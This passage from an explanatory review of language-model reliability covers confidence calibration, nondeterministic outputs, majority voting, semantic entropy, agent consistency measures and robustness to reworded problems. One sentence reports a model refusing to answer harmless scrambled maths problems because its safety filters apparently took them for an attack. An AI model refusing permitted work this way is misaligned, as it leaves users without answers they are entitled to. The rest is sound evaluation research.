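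Having a model review its own reasoning sometimes improved its calibration. The researchers gave a model its earlier reasoning trace in a new session and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one example, a model had dated an artwork to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. When asked to look for flaws, it described its earlier reasoning as guesswork and cut its confidence to 20%. Critical reviews improved calibration for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. Claude answered one chemistry question incorrectly with 90% confidence, and its confidence rose to 95% under all three versions of the review prompt.

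It is hard to tell how much the reviews detected errors and how much they just lowered confidence in every answer, since a model told to find flaws will usually find some. Calibration improved most on SimpleQA, where most answers were wrong and almost any reduction in confidence would help. On StrategyQA, where most answers were right, the harshest prompt made average calibration slightly worse. Both results are consistent with a general drop in confidence, and a measure of discrimination such as AUROC would help separate the two effects.

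### Stated confidence and internal probability

Most users see only the confidence a model states. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this stated confidence tracks the model's internal probabilities. For each multiple-choice question, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10, then compared the rating with the probability it assigned to its chosen option relative to the other options.

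They measured the match by correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation across individual questions averaged only 0.135 over all combinations of task, model and prompt. Ghosh and colleagues' small Qwen models showed a similarly weak relationship between stated confidence and other signals.

Averages hide this weakness, so someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the question-level figure. When the researchers averaged each signal for every combination, the correlation between the averages was 0.48. Much of that came from instruction-tuned models scoring higher than base models on both signals. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation was close to zero. Their internal probabilities were often near 1 and their stated scores were also bunched near the top,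 so neither signal varied enough to follow the other.

A mismatch does not show which signal is wrong, because the internal probabilities were themselves badly calibrated in instruction-tuned models. The two signals can also agree for a bad reason. On a task about humorous misspellings of famous names, they matched unusually well although accuracy was low. The researchers suggest that both may have depended on how familiar a name looked.

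They then tested whether adding a short, irrelevant remark before the task could change the number stated by three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Some remarks praised the model's previous answer, some called it full of mistakes, and some had nothing to do with the task, such as a sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

| Remark before the task | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with internal probability |
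|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

All three kinds of remark, even criticism, raised stated confidence slightly, by about two to four percentage points, although none contained any information about the question. Irrelevant remarks had about as much effect as criticism, so much of the change probably came from the extra text and not from its tone. Approval had the largest effect, so tone may also matter. The fall in correlation is a bigger problem for users, because stated confidence was already a weak signal and its correlation with internal confidence fell by between a third and a half. Asking the models to report their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

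Poorly calibrated confidence scores can still be useful for ranking answers. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and a vote weighted by the model's stated confidence was right 78.3% of the time. The prompts for the simple vote did not ask for a confidence, and this difference may have contributed to the gain. Weighted voting can work if better answers generally get higher scores, even if answers scored 8 are not right 80% of the time.

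### Do results carry over to other subjects and languages?

In Mei and colleagues' study, good calibration on one set of questions often did not carry over to another. Across the five sets, every model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose as its accuracy fell, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking the correlation between the two was −1.

A model whose confidence doesn't change with difficulty produces this pattern. If it gives 90% to everything, its ECE is 0.02 on questions where it is right 88% of the time and 0.52 where it is right 38% of the time. The first result looks like excellent calibration only because the model's accuracy on those questions happened to be close to 90%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the weakest correlation, −0.69, which suggests that its confidence adjusted more to difficulty. Each correlation is based on only five sets of questions, so the differences between models are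 uncertain.

The same pattern limits how well simple corrections work. Subtracting two points from this imaginary model's confidence would fix it on the easier questions but leave it 50 points too confident on the harder ones. To correct a model's confidence, a tester needs known correct answers from the kind of task people will use the model for.

Training on one subject has a similar limit. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before trying a question, whether they could answer it. On new kinds of task, the predictions were partly useful but less well calibrated. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked how often the model was right. In other domains, they tracked how strongly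 the model favoured one answer over the others.

Those two quantities differ when a model repeats the same mistake. A model that has learned a false date and gives it every time strongly favours one answer, so outside its training subjects it will predict that it is right. The ability to track consistency appeared early in training and carried over to other sets of questions, but the ability to track accuracy appeared later and did not. A test confined to the training subjects would therefore overstate what the model had learned.

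The evidence on languages is older. In 2022, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues tested multilingual language models much smaller than today's chatbots. Without task examples in the target language, the models were clearly poorly calibrated in languages with little training text and in those structurally unlike English. A few such examples often reduced the error substantially. Current models have seen far more text in most languages, so the size of the problem has probably changed, but good calibration in English still doesn't establish good calibration in, say, Swahili.

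### Does grading reward guessing?

One explanation for overconfident errors is that common tests reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero, so a developer who tunes a model for the highest score will get one that always guesses.

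OpenAI's summary of the paper gives an example from SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks two points higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right reverses the order, giving −51 points for o4-mini and −4 for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

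Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks penalise errors and state the penalty in the instructions. If a test wants answers only from models that are more than t confident, each wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points. AA-Omniscience, where an error costs one point, corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

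The argument explains guessing better than it explains false confidence. A model could answer every question and add that it is only 10% sure, without affecting its score under ordinary grading. To explain why models state high confidence in bad guesses, we must also assume that graders or users prefer answers that sound certain, or that nothing in training discourages false confidence.

The main technical reply is that a penalty helps only if the model can recognise when it is likely to be wrong. A threshold of 75% would not have stopped the reasoning models in Mei and colleagues' tests from giving the wrong answers to which they attached more than 85%. Kalai and colleagues could answer that training under the new rules would change those confidences. The results of Yax and colleagues suggest that it would, but mostly on subjects close to the training questions, and that confident, consistent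 mistakes elsewhere would survive. (The section on training takes up the methods themselves.)

Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, raised a commercial objection in The Conversation in 2025, arguing that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that replied "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. If so, a company could lose customers by making its model more honest. A chatbot could avoid many of those refusals by giving each answer with a probability. Benchmarks could encourage this by grading the probability with a proper score such as the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes most.

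## What changes when the same question is asked again?

Most of the calibration scores in the previous section are based on a single answer to each question. A second run can give a different answer, so part of any such score is luck. The variation is also useful, because a model that keeps changing its answer is more likely to be wrong. But some mistakes recur on every run, so asking again doesn't expose them.

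### Why identical requests get different replies

Sampling is the usual reason replies to the same question vary. But the way computers add numbers can make replies vary even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token.

A computer keeps a limited number of digits for each number, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. If it keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A large model performs billions of additions for every token, so a different order produces slightly different probabilities. If the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities, that difference can swap their ranking, and all the text that follows may change.

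Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the order of additions differs between identical requests mainly because servers process requests together in batches of varying size. The software splits up its additions differently for different batch sizes, and the size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers instead blame the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the models, which do many calculations at once and might add up the results in whatever order they finish. The paper rejects this as the main cause because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gets exactly the same result each time.

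Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are true. The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch of requests being processed together, and all 1,000 texts matched. The fix slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, standard software finished 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, and the faster of two versions with repeatable output took 42.

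A model's answers can also change with the hardware it runs on. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four models with seven or eight billion parameters at temperature zero on twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. One test used the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. In BF16, a common format that stores each number in 16 bits, the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups on this test, which is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point.

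The replies varied far more than the scores. On the 500 problems, over 90% of the model's replies differed somewhere between set-ups. When Yuan and colleagues switched to 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% differed, though this doubles the memory and time a model needs. In one pair of BF16 runs, the replies diverged at a token where the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

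Even on a single machine, changing the number format can change the output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with another 16-bit format on small models and found that the output differed for 49% to 100% of prompts. With a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, 19% of the answers to school maths problems switched between right and wrong. Such changes can largely cancel out, so two evaluations may report similar accuracy but disagree on many individual questions.

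However, responses with different text can still give the same answer. On a set of programming tasks, the same Qwen model wrote identical code in the two formats only 26.2% of the time, but the two versions both passed or both failed 97.6% of the time. Testers who want to know whether a model is consistent should compare its conclusions and ignore its phrasing. They also can't treat one run at temperature zero as the model's definitive answer, because the model might have answered differently on a busier server.

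### Taking a vote

If a model's answers differ between runs, one remedy is self-consistency. A tester sets the temperature above zero, has the model reason through the same question from scratch several times, and keeps the most common final answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* explains that the method rests on the premise that a complex problem has several routes to its one correct answer, while errors tend to differ from each other.

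Suppose a model gets a question right in 40% of runs, and the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers, 10% each. A single run is usually wrong, but a vote that picks the most common answer over many runs is almost always right. If the 60% all goes to one wrong answer instead, the vote is almost always wrong.

Recent models are often closer to the second case. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the American law school admission test, asking each question five times. On the 77 questions of an official test, the leading models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of the questions, and they repeated their few errors in all five runs. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and replaced no correct answers with wrong ones. For a much weaker seven-billion-parameter model, voting corrected 98 answers but replaced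 58 correct answers with wrong ones.

Reasoning may make errors more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) collected 74,944 samples from models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. The pattern also held for questions that the model got wrong in each mode, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because reasoning solves the easier questions and leaves those with a tempting wrong answer.

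Althoubi also tried weighting answers by the model's confidence. Across 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set, none beat a simple majority vote once the analysis allowed for the number of comparisons. The weighted and simple votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. The gain Zhang and colleagues saw with GPT-4.1 nano came from one small experiment. Weighting votes by confidence probably adds little in most cases.

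### Semantic entropy

Counting votes works when answers are numbers or letters. It is harder with free text, because different words, such as "a clot" and "a thrombosis", can mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

The method has three steps. The model first answers the same question several times, ten in their experiments. A second model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, the tester computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The simplest version takes each group's share of the answers as its probability p:

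Semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Suppose the doctor from the first section asks what is causing the woman's swollen calf, and ten runs give these answers:

| Meaning | Answers | Share (p) | −p × ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot | "a blood clot" (3), "a thrombosis" (2), "DVT" (1) | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Muscle injury | "a pulled muscle" (2), "a calf strain" (1) | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Cyst | "a ruptured cyst" (1) | 0.1 | 0.23 |

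The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different meaning. If the tester counted each of the six wordings as a different answer, the entropy would be 1.70, which would make the model look much less certain about the diagnosis than it is.

Entropy is not a probability, so a tester can't use it directly to calculate ECE or the Brier score, but can use it to calculate AUROC, which requires only a ranking. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, Farquhar and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.790 from semantic entropy, compared with 0.691 from an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 from the probability of the token "True". The models were from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and are now several generations old.

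The grouping can fail. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some runs and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Whether a year and a full date count as the same answer depends on why someone is asking.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, asked whether the grouping step is needed. They gave each of 130 prompts five times to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompts were school maths problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions such as listing three colours in a given format. A short program extracted the final answers, and the researchers used the entropy of these answers, which they call answer instability, as the uncertainty signal.

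Instability predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.51 to 0.77) because that model made few mistakes. The AUROC was 0.96 for instruction-following tasks but only 0.68 for maths and 0.66 for multiple choice. The signal was therefore weakest on the knowledge and reasoning questions that most calibration tests use.

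Arana and colleagues report that instability did as well as semantic entropy. This was nearly guaranteed, because they grouped answers by exact match on these tasks, which makes the two measures almost the same. The result supports skipping the grouping step when answers are numbers, letters or pass/fail, but provides little evidence about free text.

Five samples also give only a coarse measure of instability. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 80% of runs, that answer will appear in all five samples about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the measured instability will then be zero.

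### The mistake that comes back every time

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one run and a similar but incorrect one on the next. They say the method does not help with errors that a model learned from its training data and makes consistently.

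If the woman has a clot and the model answers "a pulled muscle" ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is zero and the confidence from counting agreement is 100%. A correct answer repeated ten times gets the same scores, so no measure based only on agreement can distinguish the two cases.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this blind spot in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled 15 answers to each question, plus the model's temperature-zero answer, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is around or below chance. It can fall below chance because some of the correct answers in the comparison vary a little, and so get higher entropy than the self-consistent errors.

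Across Qwen and Llama models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between runs became much rarer as size increased, but self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about as common or rose slightly. So as a model improves, checking for agreement catches a smaller share of its remaining mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, one overconfident leading model was wrong 48% of the time when it agreed with itself in at least 80% of runs.

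A second model may notice what the first one can't. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues used this by showing one model's answer to another and training a probe on the second model's internal numbers. Combined with a probe on the first model, it raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors in every case they tested, for example from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. How far this carries over is unclear. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found in an exploratory check that confident errors often recurred across companies' models, perhaps because they learn from similar text. (Some answers that agree on every run also collapse once the prompt contains something misleading, which the section on pushback covers.)

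### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

So far, a run has meant one answer to a question. For AI agents, a run is one attempt at a longer task, such as changing a flight booking. Testers summarise repeated runs of an agent with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Rabanser and colleagues trace pass^k to Yao and colleagues' 2024 paper on customer-service agents.

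If an agent succeeds on a task 80% of the time, independently on each run, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Which one matters depends on whether failed runs can be discarded. A programmer who can test five versions of some code and keep one that works cares about pass@5. An airline that uses an agent to issue refunds should look at pass^5, because it can't discard the wrong ones.

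Both figures mix consistency with ability. To separate them, Rabanser and colleagues start from the variance of a success-or-failure result, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on one task. The variance is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

and their outcome consistency is the average of this quantity over all the tasks. Consider two agents with five tasks each. The first always solves four of them and never solves the fifth, so p is 1 four times and 0 once, and every task scores 1. The second solves each task in four runs out of five, so every task scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

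| | Always solves four of five tasks | Solves each task 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The last row separates predictable failure from random failure, a difference that, as the first section noted, an average success rate hides.

The formula gives a perfect score of 1 to an agent that fails every task on every run, so a high score does not show competence. Using only a few runs also inflates the score. If the second agent's true success rate is 80% on each task, it will by luck succeed in all five runs on about a third of the tasks, and its measured consistency will average about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

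### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues applied this measure and eleven others to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used two tests. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that can browse the web, run code and handle files. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times. It also faced five rewordings of each task, runs in which tools or logins failed with a 20% probability, and runs with changes such as a different date format. After finishing, the agent rated its confidence.

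The researchers found that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Their overall reliability score, which averages scores for consistency, robustness and prediction of success, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Some of this small gain may just reflect higher accuracy. The prediction score is based on the Brier score, which tends to improve as accuracy rises above 50%, even when a model's confidence is no more informative.

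Outcomes had low consistency, as the first section mentioned, and the way agents worked varied too. They chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders, and the amount of computation they used on the same task varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The consistency formula may also explain the result, since a small model that fails a hard task every time counts as fully consistent on it.

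An agent's work is harder to audit when it takes different paths to the same outcome. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) compares whole sequences of actions and averages the similarity over pairs of runs. On three sets of agent tasks, this revealed instability that the average success rate did not show. The paper also suggests giving more weight to differences late in a run, since early differences may only mean that the agent gathered information in a different order.

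Most agents recovered from the changed formats and, surprisingly, from the failing tools. Rewording the instructions caused more problems, which the next section covers.

Newer models were better calibrated, and Claude models did particularly well on both tests. But discrimination on GAIA did not improve and sometimes got worse. A company could therefore use an agent's average confidence to estimate how many GAIA-type tasks will fail, but it would still have little idea which ones to check.

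Part of the apparent overconfidence in earlier agent tests came from errors in the tests. An outside team had found problems such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results. When they compared the two versions, calibration improved most on the cleaned set. An agent that correctly solves a task and reports 95% confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times and is marked wrong each time still counts as perfectly consistent.

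These results cover two tests, with one agent design for each, and the same models could produce different results with other software around them. Temperature also complicates the comparison, because a setting of zero may make models look steadier than they are at the settings people use. The reasoning models don't allow a setting of zero, so they ran at their defaults.

### Will better models make this go away?

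Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency needs to be measured separately from accuracy because agents are far from perfectly accurate on realistic tasks, and developers keep moving on to harder ones. They accept that a model that was always right would also always be consistent.

The objection is stronger than this reply suggests when the tasks stay the same. An agent that solves a routine booking 99% of the time has an outcome consistency of 0.96 on it, which most people would call steady. But a service repeats routine tasks many times, and the chance that 100 such bookings all succeed is only 37%. Greater capability reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and the GAIA results on discrimination show that at least one kind of reliability can get worse as models improve.

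Others object that people sometimes want variation. Someone who asks for ten names for a café does not want the same name ten times, and an agent that tries several routes may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can drop or reweight whichever measures don't suit their purpose. Variation is a fault when a question has one right answer, but semantic entropy relies on it to detect likely errors. A developer who made a model more consistent without making it more accurate would turn varying errors into constant ones, which are harder to catch.

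### Ten weeks of the same questions

The experiments above hold the model fixed, but the company behind a chatbot may update the model or change how it searches the web. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, comes closer to everyday use. Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about uncertainty and sources, timeliness, consistency, and fairness on civic matters.

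Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. More often, they presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several applied one nation's rules to the whole UK when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules.

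Day-to-day changes are hard to interpret. A different answer on Monday could come from sampling, an updated model, a new search result or a real change in the law, and only a change in the law is a good reason for it. Asking each question several times on the same day would help, because if the answers already differ within an hour, the differences between days need no further explanation. The outdated figures raise the opposite problem. A chatbot that gave last year's benefit rate every day for ten weeks would look consistent, and someone who asked again to make sure would become more confident in the wrong number.

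## Do answers and confidence survive a change of wording?

Two doctors describing the same patient to a model will rarely type the same sentence. If the model tells one that the patient has a clot and the other that she has pulled a muscle, the difference could come from chance, as in the previous section, or from the wording. Rabanser and colleagues found that paraphrased instructions caused trouble for the agents they tested, which coped better with failing tools.

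Testers study the problem with perturbations, which are deliberate changes to the input. The table sorts the common kinds.

| Change | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "She flew long-haul two days ago" for "two days after a long flight" | Same answer and confidence |
| Format | Bullet points instead of sentences | Same answer and confidence |
| Order | Mentions the flight before the swelling | Same answer and confidence |
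| Names | "Ms Hill" for "Ms Wood" | Same answer and confidence |
| Numbers | Twelve apples instead of eight in a school maths problem | A new answer, by the same method |
| Apparently irrelevant detail | Adds that she had a window seat | Same answer and confidence |

Only changing the numbers alters the right answer. This tests whether a model can solve a type of problem or has merely memorised one example. The other changes should not affect the answer, but even tiny ones sometimes do. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing letter case or swapping a separator drastically altered models' outputs.

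### School maths with new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, is the best-known test of how models handle changed names and numbers. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template in 50 ways and tested 25 models. The models did consistently worse on the new versions than on the originals, which the researchers took as a sign of limits in the models' logical reasoning.

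Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the models and found the evidence much weaker. The 5,000 new problems come from only 100 templates, and 50 versions of a hard problem will mostly be hard, so they provide less evidence than 5,000 unrelated problems would. The comparison also rests on just 100 original problems. For a model that gets 80% of them right, the standard error is four percentage points, so a drop of a few points may be luck. When they allowed for differences in difficulty between templates, they found a significant change for only eight of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder whatever the wording, and this explained half of the remaining cases.

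That doesn't show the models are robust, because a small but real drop can easily fall short of statistical significance in a test with 100 original problems. Długosz and colleagues also left out the part of the 2024 study in which Mirzadeh's team added irrelevant clauses to the problems.

A more recent model lost little accuracy on this kind of test. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on original and modified versions of 1,000 problems from the GSM-Symbolic dataset. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, and it got 1.8% of the problems right in the original version but wrong in the modified one. The drop in accuracy is smaller presumably because a few problems went from wrong to right.

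*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts a flip when a model answers the original problem correctly and the changed version incorrectly. Some flips would happen even if the wording stayed the same. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 100 problems, regardless of wording. It solves about 90 of the originals, then misses about nine of those 90 in their new versions, so the test records nine flips that the wording didn't cause. To isolate the effect of wording, the tester has to run the originals twice and subtract the flips between those two runs from the total. *Fragile Reasoning* sets the temperature to zero, which only partly solves the problem, because hardware and server load can still change the answers.

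### Competition problems and newer models

School maths is now too easy to separate the best models, so recent tests use competition problems. *Magenta* (2026) had one model paraphrase every problem in the AIME 2026 maths competition and another check the paraphrases. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.7% for K2-Horizon-375B and from 80.0% to 70.0% for the much smaller K2-Horizon-7B. The competition has 30 problems, so the larger model solved one fewer and the smaller model three fewer. Those differences could be due to chance.

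*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) made far more drastic changes. It rewrote AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 by 13 fixed rules, such as reversing the word order, putting "not not" before numbers and adjectives, or writing the text in a zigzag across several lines. The prompt explained how to decode the text where necessary. Averaged over the rules, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, which are both open models.

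All the models handled substituted words fairly well. The open models did worst when a rule broke words into separate letters, which is hard for models that read text in tokens of several letters. Their large drops therefore reflect trouble decoding scrambled text, which few users will ever send. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack.

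On hard problems, adding a contradictory premise may lower accuracy more than changing the wording. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a contest to predict whether a model's correct answer to a maths problem is robust. The organisers rewrite each problem in several ways, including paraphrases, new names, typos and distracting details. They call an answer spurious if any kind of rewrite lowers the model's accuracy by at least 25 percentage points. One kind adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the model should report that no solution exists. On olympiad problems, across eight systems, the contradictory premise caused a drop of at least 25 points in 43% of cases, while surface changes did so in 10% or less. These estimates come from only seven problems.

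In a separate test on easier competition problems, Ishraq and colleagues found that Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts. It gave the answer to the original problem in 44% of them. A test that checked only whether the answer stayed the same would count those attempts as successes.

### Agreement without an answer key

A tester can also measure how well a model agrees with itself across wordings, without knowing the right answers. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, write k paraphrases of a question, run each at temperature zero and compute the paraphrase consistency:

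PC@k = (number of paraphrases that get the most common answer) / k

If six of ten paraphrases get "a clot", PC@10 is 0.6. The average over many questions is what they call the model's semantic stability.

Flouro and Chadwick used the measure to evaluate a compression method that their employer, SparseTech, is developing. Compression that removed about a third of the parameters of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, raised its semantic stability from 23.8% to 55.9%. But the measure hardly changed on a set of 50 maths problems (from 0.296 to 0.316), and it fell from 0.440 to 0.232 on a set of 50 factual questions.

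One of Flouro and Chadwick's examples shows why agreement needs to be measured alongside accuracy. When they asked for the largest planet, the original model's answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and no answer appeared for more than 20% of the paraphrases. The compressed model answered "the sun" for 60% of them. They reserve the word "hallucination" for answers that vary with the wording, so they don't count this repeated answer as one. Most people would, and the claim in the paper's title depends on this definition.

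In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) kept the questions the same but changed the text before them. They asked sixteen open models whether true statements about cities, medicines and word meanings were true, false or neither. They then repeated the questions after a list of 100 statements that were neither true nor false. Some lists used familiar fiction, such as the statement that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and others used invented names, such as "Norminsk", that no model should have seen in training. Their framework, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), counts retractions, which are true statements that a model accepts at first but not after the change.

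After the lists of invented names, the models retracted 36.3% of the true statements about cities. That percentage is out of all the true statements, including many that the models had never accepted. As a share of those they had accepted, the retractions were much more common:

| Subject | Retracted after invented names | Retracted after familiar fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 59% | 43% |
| Medicines | 66% | 60% |
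| Word meanings | 53% | 45% |

Invented names did more damage in all three subjects, perhaps because the models have learned to keep well-known fiction apart from fact. No list contained ordinary true statements for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage came simply from putting 100 extra sentences before the question. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, even an irrelevant remark about a toaster changed the models' stated confidence.

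In another version of the experiment, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to recognise true statements from a model's internal activations, then relabelled the invented statements as true and trained it again. The new probe rejected 32.7% of the true statements about word meanings after the old one had accepted them, but only 2.1% of those about cities. The language model itself does not change, so these retractions show how close invented statements lie to true ones inside the model and are weaker evidence about how it would answer a user.

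### Three measures for confidence

A model can give the same answer when a question is reworded, yet its confidence in that answer can fall from 90% to 60%. Xia and colleagues defined three measures to detect this and related faults. Their term "stability" covers only different wordings of the same answer.

Robustness concerns changes to the prompt. For each question, the tester tries several prompts, keeps those that lead to equivalent answers and takes the standard deviation (SD) of their confidences. With N questions,

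Robustness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ SD(confidences across prompts)

For stability, the tester keeps one prompt, samples several answers to each question and groups them by meaning. The formula uses the largest group:

Stability = 1 − (1/N) × Σ SD(confidences in the largest group)

Sensitivity compares the largest group with the smallest:

Sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ |D(largest, smallest) − D(largest, largest)|

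Here D is the average gap in confidence between an answer from one group and an answer from the other. The second D removes the variation that occurs even when the meaning stays the same.

Suppose the model gives four answers about the swollen calf: "a blood clot" with 80% confidence, "a thrombosis" with 70%, "DVT" with 60% and "a pulled muscle" with 40%. The first three form the largest group, and the standard deviation of their confidences is 0.08, so stability is 0.92. Their confidences differ on average by 0.30 from that of "a pulled muscle" and by 0.09 from one another (counting each answer's zero difference from itself), so sensitivity is 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21.

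Now suppose all four answers get 70%. The standard deviation is zero, so stability is a perfect 1. Every gap is also zero, so sensitivity is 0. Any other constant confidence, however unsuitable, would get the same scores and would also be perfectly robust. We therefore can't interpret a high stability score without knowing the sensitivity.

### Confidence that barely reacts to the answer

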